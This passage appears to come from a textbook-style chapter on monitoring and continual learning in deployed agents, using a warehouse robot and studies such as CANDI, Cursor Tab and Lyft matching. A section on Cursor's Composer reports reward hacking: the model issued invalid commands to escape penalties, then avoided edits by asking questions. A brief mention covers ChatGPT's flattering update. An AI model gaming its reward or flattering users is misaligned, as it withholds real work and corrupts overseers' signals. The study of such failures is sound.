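Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, show how much such dependence can matter. They studied models that forecast electricity use, traffic, weather and transformer data 96 steps ahead. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values, so their errors are closely related. In a simulation with nothing to detect, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with a false alarm from two or three out of 60 to 58 or 59. When they replayed WATCH on 180 real series without injected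 faults, it raised an alarm in every one, usually within about 25 steps. In 141 of them, the alarm came before the weighting could begin. Han and colleagues chose the input features and settings for this replay, so a different set-up might do better.

### Detectors that update during use

Other researchers let the detector itself learn from incoming data. *CANDI* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder, which flags readings that it reconstructs badly. An earlier method updated the network on readings it already scored as normal, but Kim and colleagues argue that the network can learn more from readings it wrongly flags. Their method therefore looks for flagged readings that resemble high-scoring examples in healthy data. It trains small add-on modules on these and on some moderately scored readings, and leaves the original network frozen.

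On data from one server, the AUROC was 0.719 without updates, 0.772 with the earlier method and 0.867 with CANDI. On another server, it rose from 0.451 without updates to 0.717. The researchers picked five servers whose normal behaviour had clearly shifted, which favours a method that adapts.

CANDI also learned from many real faults. On the first server, 497 of the 4,332 flagged readings that it treated as harmless were anomalies. Including those among the moderately scored readings, the updates used 675 of the 943 anomalies in the test data. Detection still improved, perhaps because anomalies made up only 3.5% of the data used for updating. A lasting fault, such as a worn bearing, would make up a far larger share.

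*When Normality Shifts* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this contamination in tabular data. Its method updates on the readings it is most confident are normal and trains the network to keep reconstructing the most suspicious ones badly. They report the best overall results on 15 datasets with artificial shifts. But the method updates on the whole test set before it gives final scores, and a monitor that has to raise an alarm immediately can't do that.

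Updating a detector only on normal data may not improve it, even when that data is selected perfectly. In *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the benchmarks' labels to exclude every known anomaly from the updates. They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when most of the top-scoring readings are real anomalies. Updating gave a clear gain over a frozen detector in 90 of 180 combinations of dataset, optimiser and random seed, and the effects ranged from a loss of 22 percentage points to a gain of 58. When the detector had to guess which readings were normal, only 27 combinations showed a clear gain.

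Updating the network reduced its reconstruction error on normal data in all 180 combinations, but detection got worse in 75 of them. A network that learns to reconstruct new normal readings may also get better at reconstructing faults, which would bring the scores of normal and faulty readings closer together. The 180 combinations come from only nine groups of datasets, so these counts are a rough guide to how often updating helps.

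*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) describes a detector that keeps a list of normal patterns and can add, deactivate and revive them. This would suit recurring changes, such as grease that thickens every winter. However, the detector decides whether an unfamiliar pattern is new normal behaviour partly by how often it appears, so it could accept a permanent fault as normal.

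These four studies used recorded data rather than working agents, so updating the monitor couldn't affect what happened next. In deployment, an operator could leave a robot running because the updated monitor had stopped raising alarms.

### Keeping a fixed anchor

In the first example, the drift disappeared from the monitor's scores, but its records still showed that the fast baseline had risen by almost five standard deviations. An operator can detect such drift by storing the original baseline as a fixed *anchor*. Comparing each reading with the fast baseline reveals sudden changes, and comparing the fast baseline with the anchor reveals slow ones. If an alarm goes off when the fast baseline is one standard deviation from the anchor, the operator learns of the worn bearing within about 1,000 steps.

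Han and colleagues tested a similar arrangement. They added a small learning module to correct a frozen model's forecasts, then permanently shifted the data. The module adapted to the shift within 96 steps, while the frozen model's errors stayed at 14 to 17 times their earlier level for at least 2,000 steps. A detector monitoring the frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without a shift. A detector of the same kind monitoring the module's errors never raised an alarm in that time.

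Minato and colleagues found a similar contrast on simulated financial data. A close relative of CUSUM detected none of 1,080 changes when it monitored the errors of the adaptive forest, but 913 when it monitored those of a forest that didn't replace its trees. The second forest was a worse predictor, with about 75% accuracy after a severe change in another test, compared with 98% for the adaptive one. An operator could run both, using the adaptive forest's predictions and monitoring the other's errors. However, a different detector, which compares average errors in successive stretches of data, caught 1,063 of the changes using the adaptive forest's errors alone.

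*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) studies AI agents that act on behalf of others. It describes a monitor that compared an agent's current behaviour with its recent history. As the agent's use of tools drifted, the anomaly score rose to 0.388, then fell to 0.270 as the drifted behaviour filled the history. The paper recommends also comparing the agent's behaviour with what its owner originally authorised.

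An anchor can't tell a benign change from a harmful one any better than other rules can. Thick grease and a failing bearing both pull the fast baseline away from it. What it does is keep the alarm open until somebody brings in outside information, so the operator has to make one decision per lasting change. The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Slowly failing bearing | Harmless new floor |
|---|---|---|
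| Fixed baseline | Alarm once the wear is large enough | Alarms until someone resets the baseline |
| Fast baseline alone | Usually no alarm | Brief alarm |
| Fast baseline with anchor | Alarm once the baseline has moved far enough | Brief alarm, then one open alarm until someone approves the floor |

### Approving a new normal

If staff approve the new floor by moving the anchor to the robot's present readings, they may also accept as normal the readings from a bearing that began to fail that week. Comparing the robot with others in the fleet can help to distinguish the floor's effect from a fault. Suppose that, on the new floor, average current rises by 1.0 standard deviation across the fleet but by 1.6 in one robot. Staff can move every anchor by 1.0 and leave that robot's remaining deviation of 0.6 unapproved until a mechanic has inspected the robot.

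Approval takes time, and staff may be tempted to automate it. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studied detectors that store new examples and use them to judge later ones. Early mistakes led to more mistakes, until wrongly admitted examples made up over 90% of the store. When the detectors used a frozen set of reference data to decide what to admit, that share never exceeded about 11%. However, even with the cleaner store, they were no better at detection than a frozen detector.

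The monitor could also stop learning while an alarm is open, so that it absorbs no more of a possible fault, but it may already have absorbed most of it. With a = 0.1 and an alarm 18 steps after a jump, the baseline has absorbed 85% of the jump. To undo this, the monitor would have to restore a copy of the baseline from before the change, which means storing old copies and estimating when the change began.

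### What to do about an alarm

Han and colleagues also compared two automatic responses to an alarm in their forecasting system. One paused the learning module for 480 steps but kept using its corrections, while the other paused it and used the frozen model's forecasts instead. They tested each response on corrupted feedback, which the system should ignore, and on a real, lasting change, which it should learn. The table shows the typical forecast error divided by that of a system that ignored the alarm and kept learning, so a figure below 1 means the response helped.

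| What happened | When feedback arrived | Pause learning | Hand over to frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted feedback | At once | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| Corrupted feedback | 96 steps later | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| Real change | At once | 1.42 | 6.66 |
| Real change | 96 steps later | 1.03 | 1.99 |

Handing over cut the error by about a third when the feedback was corrupted, but at least doubled it when the change was real. The alarm did not distinguish between the two cases. Pausing was a little worse than doing nothing in every case, perhaps because the module had already learned from the bad feedback before the alarm came.

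An automatic response can also do more damage than the change it reacts to. An earlier version of the system reset the learning module's estimate of its own uncertainty after each alarm, which made it overreact to the data that followed. With immediate feedback, forecast errors grew out of control in 60 of 450 runs. When the researchers removed only the reset, this happened in just one run.

A robot, unlike a forecasting system, also has the milder option of acting more cautiously. At 2 metres per second, the warehouse robot overshoots the packing station on the new floor, where the friction coefficient is 0.3. At 1.7 metres per second, it stops in 49 centimetres, just within the 50 available. At 1 metre per second, it would stop in time even with a coefficient of about 0.1, so staff don't need to know the exact friction to choose a safe speed.

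Driving slowly doesn't help if the brake has failed. It also avoids the hard stops that would show how much grip the floor has, and it may set off a monitor fitted to data from faster driving.

The robot could hand over control to a person or to a simpler controller. Either must cope with the conditions that caused the alarm, and a simple controller tuned for the old floor will also overshoot. If the backup uses the same smeared camera, its input will be faulty too.

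Shutdown deals with the widest range of faults, if stopping is safe. A robot can stop safely in its charging bay, but if it stops in a crossing it blocks the other robots. Loon's balloons had no equivalent of parking.

### Alert fatigue

The best response also depends on how often alarms are false. Suppose each robot's monitor raises two false alarms a day, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 3, and each robot develops a real fault once in 100 days. Even if the monitor catches every fault, only one alarm in 201 is real. Shutting the robot down after every alarm then makes sense only if a missed fault does more than 200 times as much harm as a needless stop. A fault that could injure someone easily meets that condition, but one that delays a few deliveries probably doesn't.

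With 50 robots, staff face 100 false alarms a day, which take more than eight hours to investigate at five minutes each. If only one alarm in 201 reveals a real fault, staff will probably start to dismiss alarms without looking, so faults the monitor catches may still go unrepaired.

A graded response can save their attention for the alarms that need it. Suppose the robot slows down automatically after one high score and calls a person only after two in a row. If the checks are independent, each robot now calls someone by mistake about once a year, and the whole fleet does so about once every eight days. Nearly four calls in five are about real faults. A fault that adds 4 to the score takes an average of 2.6 minutes to trigger a call, up from 1.2.

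For a smaller fault, one that adds 1, the average delay rises from 44 minutes to 33 hours, so the operator would still need a detector that accumulates evidence over time. A single hard knock would never trigger a call. The checks aren't really independent, so mistaken calls would probably be more common than this estimate.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes a graded policy for classifiers that block unsafe inputs, based on an alarm for shifting data and the rating of a second classifier. If the alarm sounds and both classifiers rate an input as unsafe, staff investigate the shift and label a sample of the data. If there is no alarm but the main classifier accepts an input that the second rates as moderately likely to be unsafe, a person reviews it. If the second classifier instead rates the input as almost certainly unsafe,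 the case is escalated immediately.

Alert fatigue also makes human approval a less reliable check on changes to the baseline. Staff who have approved a hundred harmless changes may approve the next one without checking it. The approved baseline then follows the readings after a short delay, and a slow fault can pass in a series of small approvals. An operator could measure this by occasionally adding a recorded fault to the approval queue and counting how often staff approve it.

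## Should a deployed agent keep learning?

Approving the new floor as normal stops the alarm but doesn't change how the robot brakes. The robot will keep sliding past the packing station until it gets a new policy. It could learn one while it works, which would avoid the delay of having engineers retrain it, but it would then act in ways nobody had tested.

### What it means never to stop learning

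Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, say that a problem calls for continual reinforcement learning if "the best agents never stop learning". They define an agent as a rule that gives a probability for each action after any history of actions and observations. The designer chooses a set of simpler agents, called the *basis*, such as all the policies that one neural network can represent with different weights. Learning means switching between members of the basis as experience accumulates. An agent stops learning if, from some point on, it always behaves like the same member. The problem is continual, relative to that basis, if none of the best agents ever stops learning.

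Whether an agent counts as a continual learner can depend on the choice of basis. Sodhani and colleagues' policy has frozen weights but infers the current floor from recent transitions. If the basis contains only policies that react to the present state, a robot with this policy keeps switching between them as floors change, so it counts as a continual learner. If the basis contains every version of the whole network, including its memory, the robot does not count, because it settled on one member before deployment. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence and argue that a basis can usually be chosen from practical limits, such as the available memory. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a given agent will ever stop learning.

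Their experiment used a small grid with ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. At every step, the environment switched version with probability 0.001, so a version lasted about 1,000 steps on average. The agents couldn't see which version they were in. They used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q of each action's long-run reward and moves it part of the way towards each new result:

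Q ← Q + α (new result − Q)

Over 250 runs, an agent that kept α at 0.1 earned more reward than one that gradually reduced it to zero. With α = 0.1, an estimate closes 90% of the gap to a new value in 22 updates. Once α has fallen to 0.0001, this takes about 23,000 updates, during which the environment switches at least 23 times on average. Abel and colleagues call the result unsurprising because they designed the task so that no fixed policy could be best.

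### The argument against freezing

Behdin and colleagues apply this definition to agents in use. Their argument has five steps:

1. Many deployed agents still receive a reward that shows how well they are doing, a situation the paper calls *measurable deployment*.
2. The world is too complex for such an agent to represent the best policy, or to find it with the time, data and computing power available.
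3. The world also keeps changing, through the agent's own actions, outside events, new goals and unfamiliar situations.
4. No fixed policy within the agent's reach is therefore best in every situation, so the best agents keep adapting.
5. Engineers should therefore deploy agents that keep learning.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the best possible agents to the agents that engineers can build. A perfect learner would outperform a frozen policy in a changing warehouse, but a real one may forget old skills or learn from a faulty reward. Engineers therefore have to test case by case whether a real learner does better than the frozen policy.

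Behdin and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as checkers, which is solved. They also accept that regular retraining can count as continual learning if the agent itself decides when to retrain. They object to people making that decision, because updates then depend on what those people know. In their illustrative sketch, a fixed policy's performance falls steadily until retraining restores it, while a continual learner's performance stays near the top.

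The fixed policy loses more reward when conditions change faster. The robot's braking policy stayed safe for nine months under the slow floor wear described earlier, so retraining it twice a year would be enough. Taxi demand can change within an hour, so a policy retrained weekly would usually be out of date.

### Cursor Tab

Behdin and colleagues support their case with two commercial systems. One is Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains the model on users' reactions to these suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

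In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, showing it earns an average of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so the company releases each version to users before it calculates the next update. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

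The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30. The benefit is fewer rejections, about 49 instead of 70.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe no separate test of a new version before its release, so users' reactions seem to have been the main check. They compare the new model with its predecessor, not with a copy that stopped learning partway through. Their figures show that learning from users helped, but not that it should continue indefinitely.

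### Lyft's driver matching

The other system matches drivers with riders at Lyft, as Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe. Every few seconds, it assigns free drivers to waiting riders. The nearest driver isn't always the best choice, because each trip also determines where the driver will be free next. The system therefore estimates V(s), the amount that a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours. After each match, it updates the estimate:

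V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γᵈ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the fare, s′ is the destination and d is the length of the trip. The part in square brackets also measures how good the trip is for the driver. Suppose a driver is in a place worth $100. Ignoring the discount, a $20 trip to a place worth $90 is worth $10 more than average, while a $25 trip to a place worth $70 is worth $5 less. The system adjusts these figures for possible cancellations and uses them to choose matches.

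The estimates can follow sudden changes. In Miami, they rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and fell back within days. Lyft calculated them as weighted sums over zones, times and vehicle types. It decided against neural networks because they weren't transparent enough for such an important system.

Lyft tested the new method for a month by switching it on and off for everyone in a region, reversing the schedule in the second week. An ordinary A/B test wouldn't have worked because both groups of users would have shared the same drivers. The benefits took two to three hours to stabilise, so each on or off period had to last more than four hours.

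The method reduced requests left without a driver by 13% and rider cancellations by 3%. Lyft estimated the additional revenue at over $30 million a year and introduced the method everywhere in late 2021. But the comparison was with more short-sighted matching, not with a frozen version of V, so the gain combines the benefits of planning ahead and continual learning.

The estimates also kept changing after the trial, so its approval covered a way of learning rather than a fixed policy. That is easier to accept when a mistake means a longer wait for a car. An early version made a significant number of poor matches because it left out some details of how the market works.

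### Can the reward be trusted?

Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to rewards that can be trusted, and give click rates, revenue and acceptance rates as examples. The ChatGPT update of April 2025 showed that user ratings can mislead. Cursor later had a similar problem with Composer, a model that does programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer's developer could release a new version as often as every five hours. Each version must first pass regression tests. In A/B tests, users kept 2.28% more of Composer's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

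Composer also learned to exploit its reward. The training system discarded any example that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer then learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It made fewer and fewer edits until the engineers noticed and changed the reward.

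Tab's reward has a similar feature, since showing nothing earns zero. This produces the restraint that Tab's designers wanted, although in Composer the feature let the model avoid difficult work.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each exploit shows developers a flaw they can fix. This is true only if users dislike the result and somebody is checking. For example, users who enjoyed ChatGPT's flattery had no reason to report it.

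A faulty reward is also much more dangerous when the agent is still learning than when its policy is frozen. With a frozen policy, the robot would have kept delivering its bins after the warehouse installed the long-range scanner.

### Is a frozen policy any safer?

Engineers can test a frozen policy thoroughly before deploying it, but Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed policy becomes unsafe as the world changes unless people intervene, which has its own risks. They also cite the large body of research on safe reinforcement learning as a sign that safety requires adaptation. The amount of research shows that many people are working on the problem, but it doesn't show that they have solved it.

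A fixed policy can be tested for longer than one that keeps learning. To be 95% confident that a policy causes fewer than one collision in 10,000 deliveries, engineers need about 30,000 deliveries without a collision. One robot making a delivery every two minutes would take about six weeks. If its policy changed every two hours, each version would make only 60 deliveries. Even a fleet of 50 robots sharing the same policy would make only 3,000 before the next update.

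However, the six-week test is valid only while conditions stay the same. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) found problems with both approaches in a simulated web service. Their agent decided how long to wait before sending a copy of a slow request to a second server. Copies can reduce delays but add to the servers' load. An agent trained in advance performed poorly when the workload differed greatly from its training. An agent that learned during use could make delays grow without limit, but a simple safeguard kept them bounded while it learned.

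### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A neural network uses many of the same weights for different situations, so learning about a new situation can overwrite what it learned about an old one. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. After a month on the new floor, the robot may no longer brake properly on the old one.

In Hamadanian and colleagues' web service, a single continually trained agent had to relearn earlier workloads when they returned. The researchers tried storing old experience and training on it again, but the agent still forgot old workloads when the store was small, and it learned new ones poorly when the store was large because they made up so little of the data. Training a separate policy for each workload was more reliable, and it still worked well when the detector that chose among the policies was wrong 10% of the time.

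A network can also have the opposite problem, *loss of plasticity*, in which long training makes it worse at learning anything new. Dohare and colleagues studied this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). Their remedy was to keep resetting the least-used parts of the network. Their tests included simulated bodies whose friction changed from task to task, according to Chua and colleagues.

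In the tests with gradually changing body mass described earlier, protecting old knowledge worked better than resets. The best method keeps a chain of copies of the network's weights, and only the first copy learns directly from experience. At every step, each copy moves slightly towards its neighbours, and copies further along the chain move more slowly. The slow copies pull the first one back towards its earlier weights.

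Chua and colleagues found that six or nine extra copies worked better than three, and that enlarging an ordinary network didn't work as well as adding copies. The method also helped when the mass changed randomly or without repeating. But they measured performance rather than plasticity, so loss of plasticity may still matter for a robot that learns for years.

### Keeping within safety limits while learning

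Remembering an old task is not enough if the agent breaks safety limits while it learns a new one. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested both abilities on three simulated robots:

- A two-legged cheetah has to run as fast as possible without exceeding 3.21 metres per second. Every million steps, it loses its front or back leg or gets it back.
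- A four-legged ant has a limit of 2.62 metres per second and loses its two front or two back legs on the same schedule.
- A robot arm closes a tap, presses a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. The task changes every two million steps. A mug of coffee stands in the way, and the cost is the angle at which it tilts.

The researchers compared eight algorithms. PPO is a standard method that does not account for the safety limit. CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID are designed to keep the average cost below a limit, while experience replay and PPO+EWC are designed to prevent forgetting. The researchers designed the other two, Safe EWC and CF-EWC, to do both.

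EWC stands for elastic weight consolidation. When the agent learns a new task, this method adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to an old one:

Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old policy depended on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Safe EWC also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. CF-EWC instead penalizes changes less for weights associated with costly actions.

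The table shows the results for the cheetah and the arm. Forgetting is the drop in performance between leaving a task and returning to it, divided by how much the agent improved while learning the task.

| Algorithm | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
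| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 0.03 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.17 | 667 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.51 | 126,259 |

On the cheetah, Safe EWC had the lowest cost and little forgetting. On the ant, its cost was 312, compared with 801 to 1,010 for the three purely safe methods, and it earned about the same reward. But with the arm, it failed about six times out of seven. CF-EWC was no safer than methods that ignored the limit, so making unsafe weights easier to change wasn't enough to prevent violations.

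Some of the good scores reflect poor task performance. Experience replay had a low cost on the cheetah mainly because the cheetah ran slowly, and the method ran out of memory on the other two robots. CPPO-PID almost never succeeded with the arm, so it had little learned performance to forget. The averages also come from only five runs, and the results varied widely between runs. For PPO on the arm, the standard deviation of the cost was more than twice the average.

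Safety violations rose when a new task began, even though the safety limit hadn't changed. CPO's safety cost jumped when the arm first switched from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned. Safe EWC avoided these jumps but rarely completed its tasks. The comparison included no frozen policy, so it doesn't show that freezing would have been safer. A frozen policy trained on four legs might also break the limit with two, and it couldn't learn to correct the problem.

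Coursey and colleagues told the agents in these tests when each task began, so the agents didn't have to detect any of the changes. The EWC methods need this information to save the old weights at the right moment. If an alarm comes late, the agent will save weights that the new task has already altered. Gradual wear in a bearing is even harder to handle because it has no clear moment of change. The researchers considered their assumption reasonable because losing a leg is so obvious, but they acknowledge that real changes can be subtler.

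Hamadanian and colleagues did test detection on recorded traffic from a real web service. They tried MBCD, the detector that had quickly recognised changes to a simulated cheetah. With its default settings, it created hundreds of models. After tuning, it still did no better than a single ordinary learner, because the traffic was noisy and changed either too smoothly or too quickly. A simpler detector that used the rate and size of requests worked better. However, they fitted it to the same traffic, so it had information about the future that a deployed detector would lack.

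### Safeguards for a learner

The safeguard in Hamadanian and colleagues' web service was a fallback policy. If any server had more than 50 requests waiting, the fallback took over and stopped sending copies. The agent regained control once every queue had fallen below three. The large gap between these thresholds kept control from switching too often. The method worked because the engineers knew that stopping the copies would let the queues shrink. For the warehouse robot, a similar fallback might be to slow down to 1 metre per second.

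Tomashevskiy warns that fixed safety constraints written for the original conditions may be unsafe after those conditions change. On the resurfaced floor, for example, a learner could obey the old speed limit and still slide past the packing station.

Engineers can also give the agent control gradually. In a video-streaming test, Hamadanian and colleagues at first let the agent choose the picture quality only where a mistake would do no harm. An existing policy made the other choices, and the agent took over more of them as it learned.

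Another safeguard is to replace the policy only if the new one is likely to do better. In 2020, Chandak and colleagues proposed a method for doing this in environments that change smoothly. It forecasts each policy's performance from past data, like the curve-fitting method described earlier, and allows the switch only if the forecast improvement is large enough compared with the uncertainty. Suppose the new policy is forecast to score 0.08 points more per delivery next month than the old one. The robot should switch if the margin of error is 0.05, but keep the old policy if it is 0.10.

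These forecasts reweight old records. If the old policy brakes early on 10% of stops and the new one would do so on 50%, each recorded early stop counts five times as much. If the old policy never brakes early, the records contain no information about what early braking would do. "Safe" here means only that the average reward is unlikely to fall. The forecast will also be wrong if a contractor resurfaces the floor next week.

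Gazi and colleagues describe a compromise between freezing an agent and letting it learn continuously. The agent learns during a deployment, then people analyse its data and revise the system before the next one. Gazi and colleagues focus mainly on systems that interact with people, such as phone apps that send health advice. Such an app can't experiment freely, because users may delete it. Its sensors and the available treatments may also change within a few years, and a learning algorithm can't redesign itself to use measurements it has never had.

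In a warehouse, each release could start in a simulator, continue on one slow robot in an empty aisle, and reach the whole fleet only after several weeks. This would be fast enough to keep up with gradual wear, but too slow after a change of floor. In that case, the robots could use the cautious fallback until the new release reached them.

### Did the world change, or the agent?

A robot that keeps learning is also harder to monitor, because the monitor's reference data go out of date whenever the robot's policy changes. If the robot starts taking corners faster, the monitor has to distinguish a change in the floor from a better way of cornering that the robot has learned. Depending on the cause, the right response may be to approve the new behaviour, inspect the wheels or undo the last update.

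A frozen copy of the policy can help. If the copy controls the robot for a few deliveries each day, a change in its results can't come from learning. The operator can then compare its results with the learner's:

| Frozen copy | Learner | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Nothing has changed that affects deliveries |
| Worse | Steady | The world or the robot's body has changed, and the learner has adapted |
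| Steady | Worse | The learner has gone wrong |
| Worse | Worse | Conditions have changed, and the learner has not adapted |

A learner can mask the worn bearing in the second row by pushing the motors harder. On the Rusting Pendulum, Behdin and colleagues treated the gap between the learner and its frozen copies as an argument for continual learning, but the gap also shows the rust, which was not visible in the learner's reward.

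Test deliveries reveal faults slowly. Suppose one delivery in 50 uses the frozen copy, which gives about 14 tests a day. If a fault lengthens a delivery by half a standard deviation and the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 tests, the CUSUM formula gives a detection delay of about 74 tests, or five days. Testing more often would shorten this delay, but the robot would spend more time using an outdated policy.

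The copy may also be unsafe to use after a change. Engineers can limit it to low speeds or an empty test aisle. They can also give it the learner's observations and record what it would have done, without letting it control the robot. If the learner brakes 70 centimetres from the station and the copy would have braked at 50, learning has moved the braking point 20 centimetres farther from the station. The engineers can then check whether the floor justifies braking earlier. This comparison doesn't show what would have happened if the copy had been in control.

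A frozen copy also can't show whether the learner caused a change in the world. If the learner always waits at the crossing, other robots may learn to go without looking, and the frozen copy will have more jams. To find out whether the learner was responsible, the operator could switch it on and off across the fleet, as Lyft did with its matching system. Lyft's drivers took two or three hours to adjust after each switch, but the other robots would need at least a day if they retrain every night.
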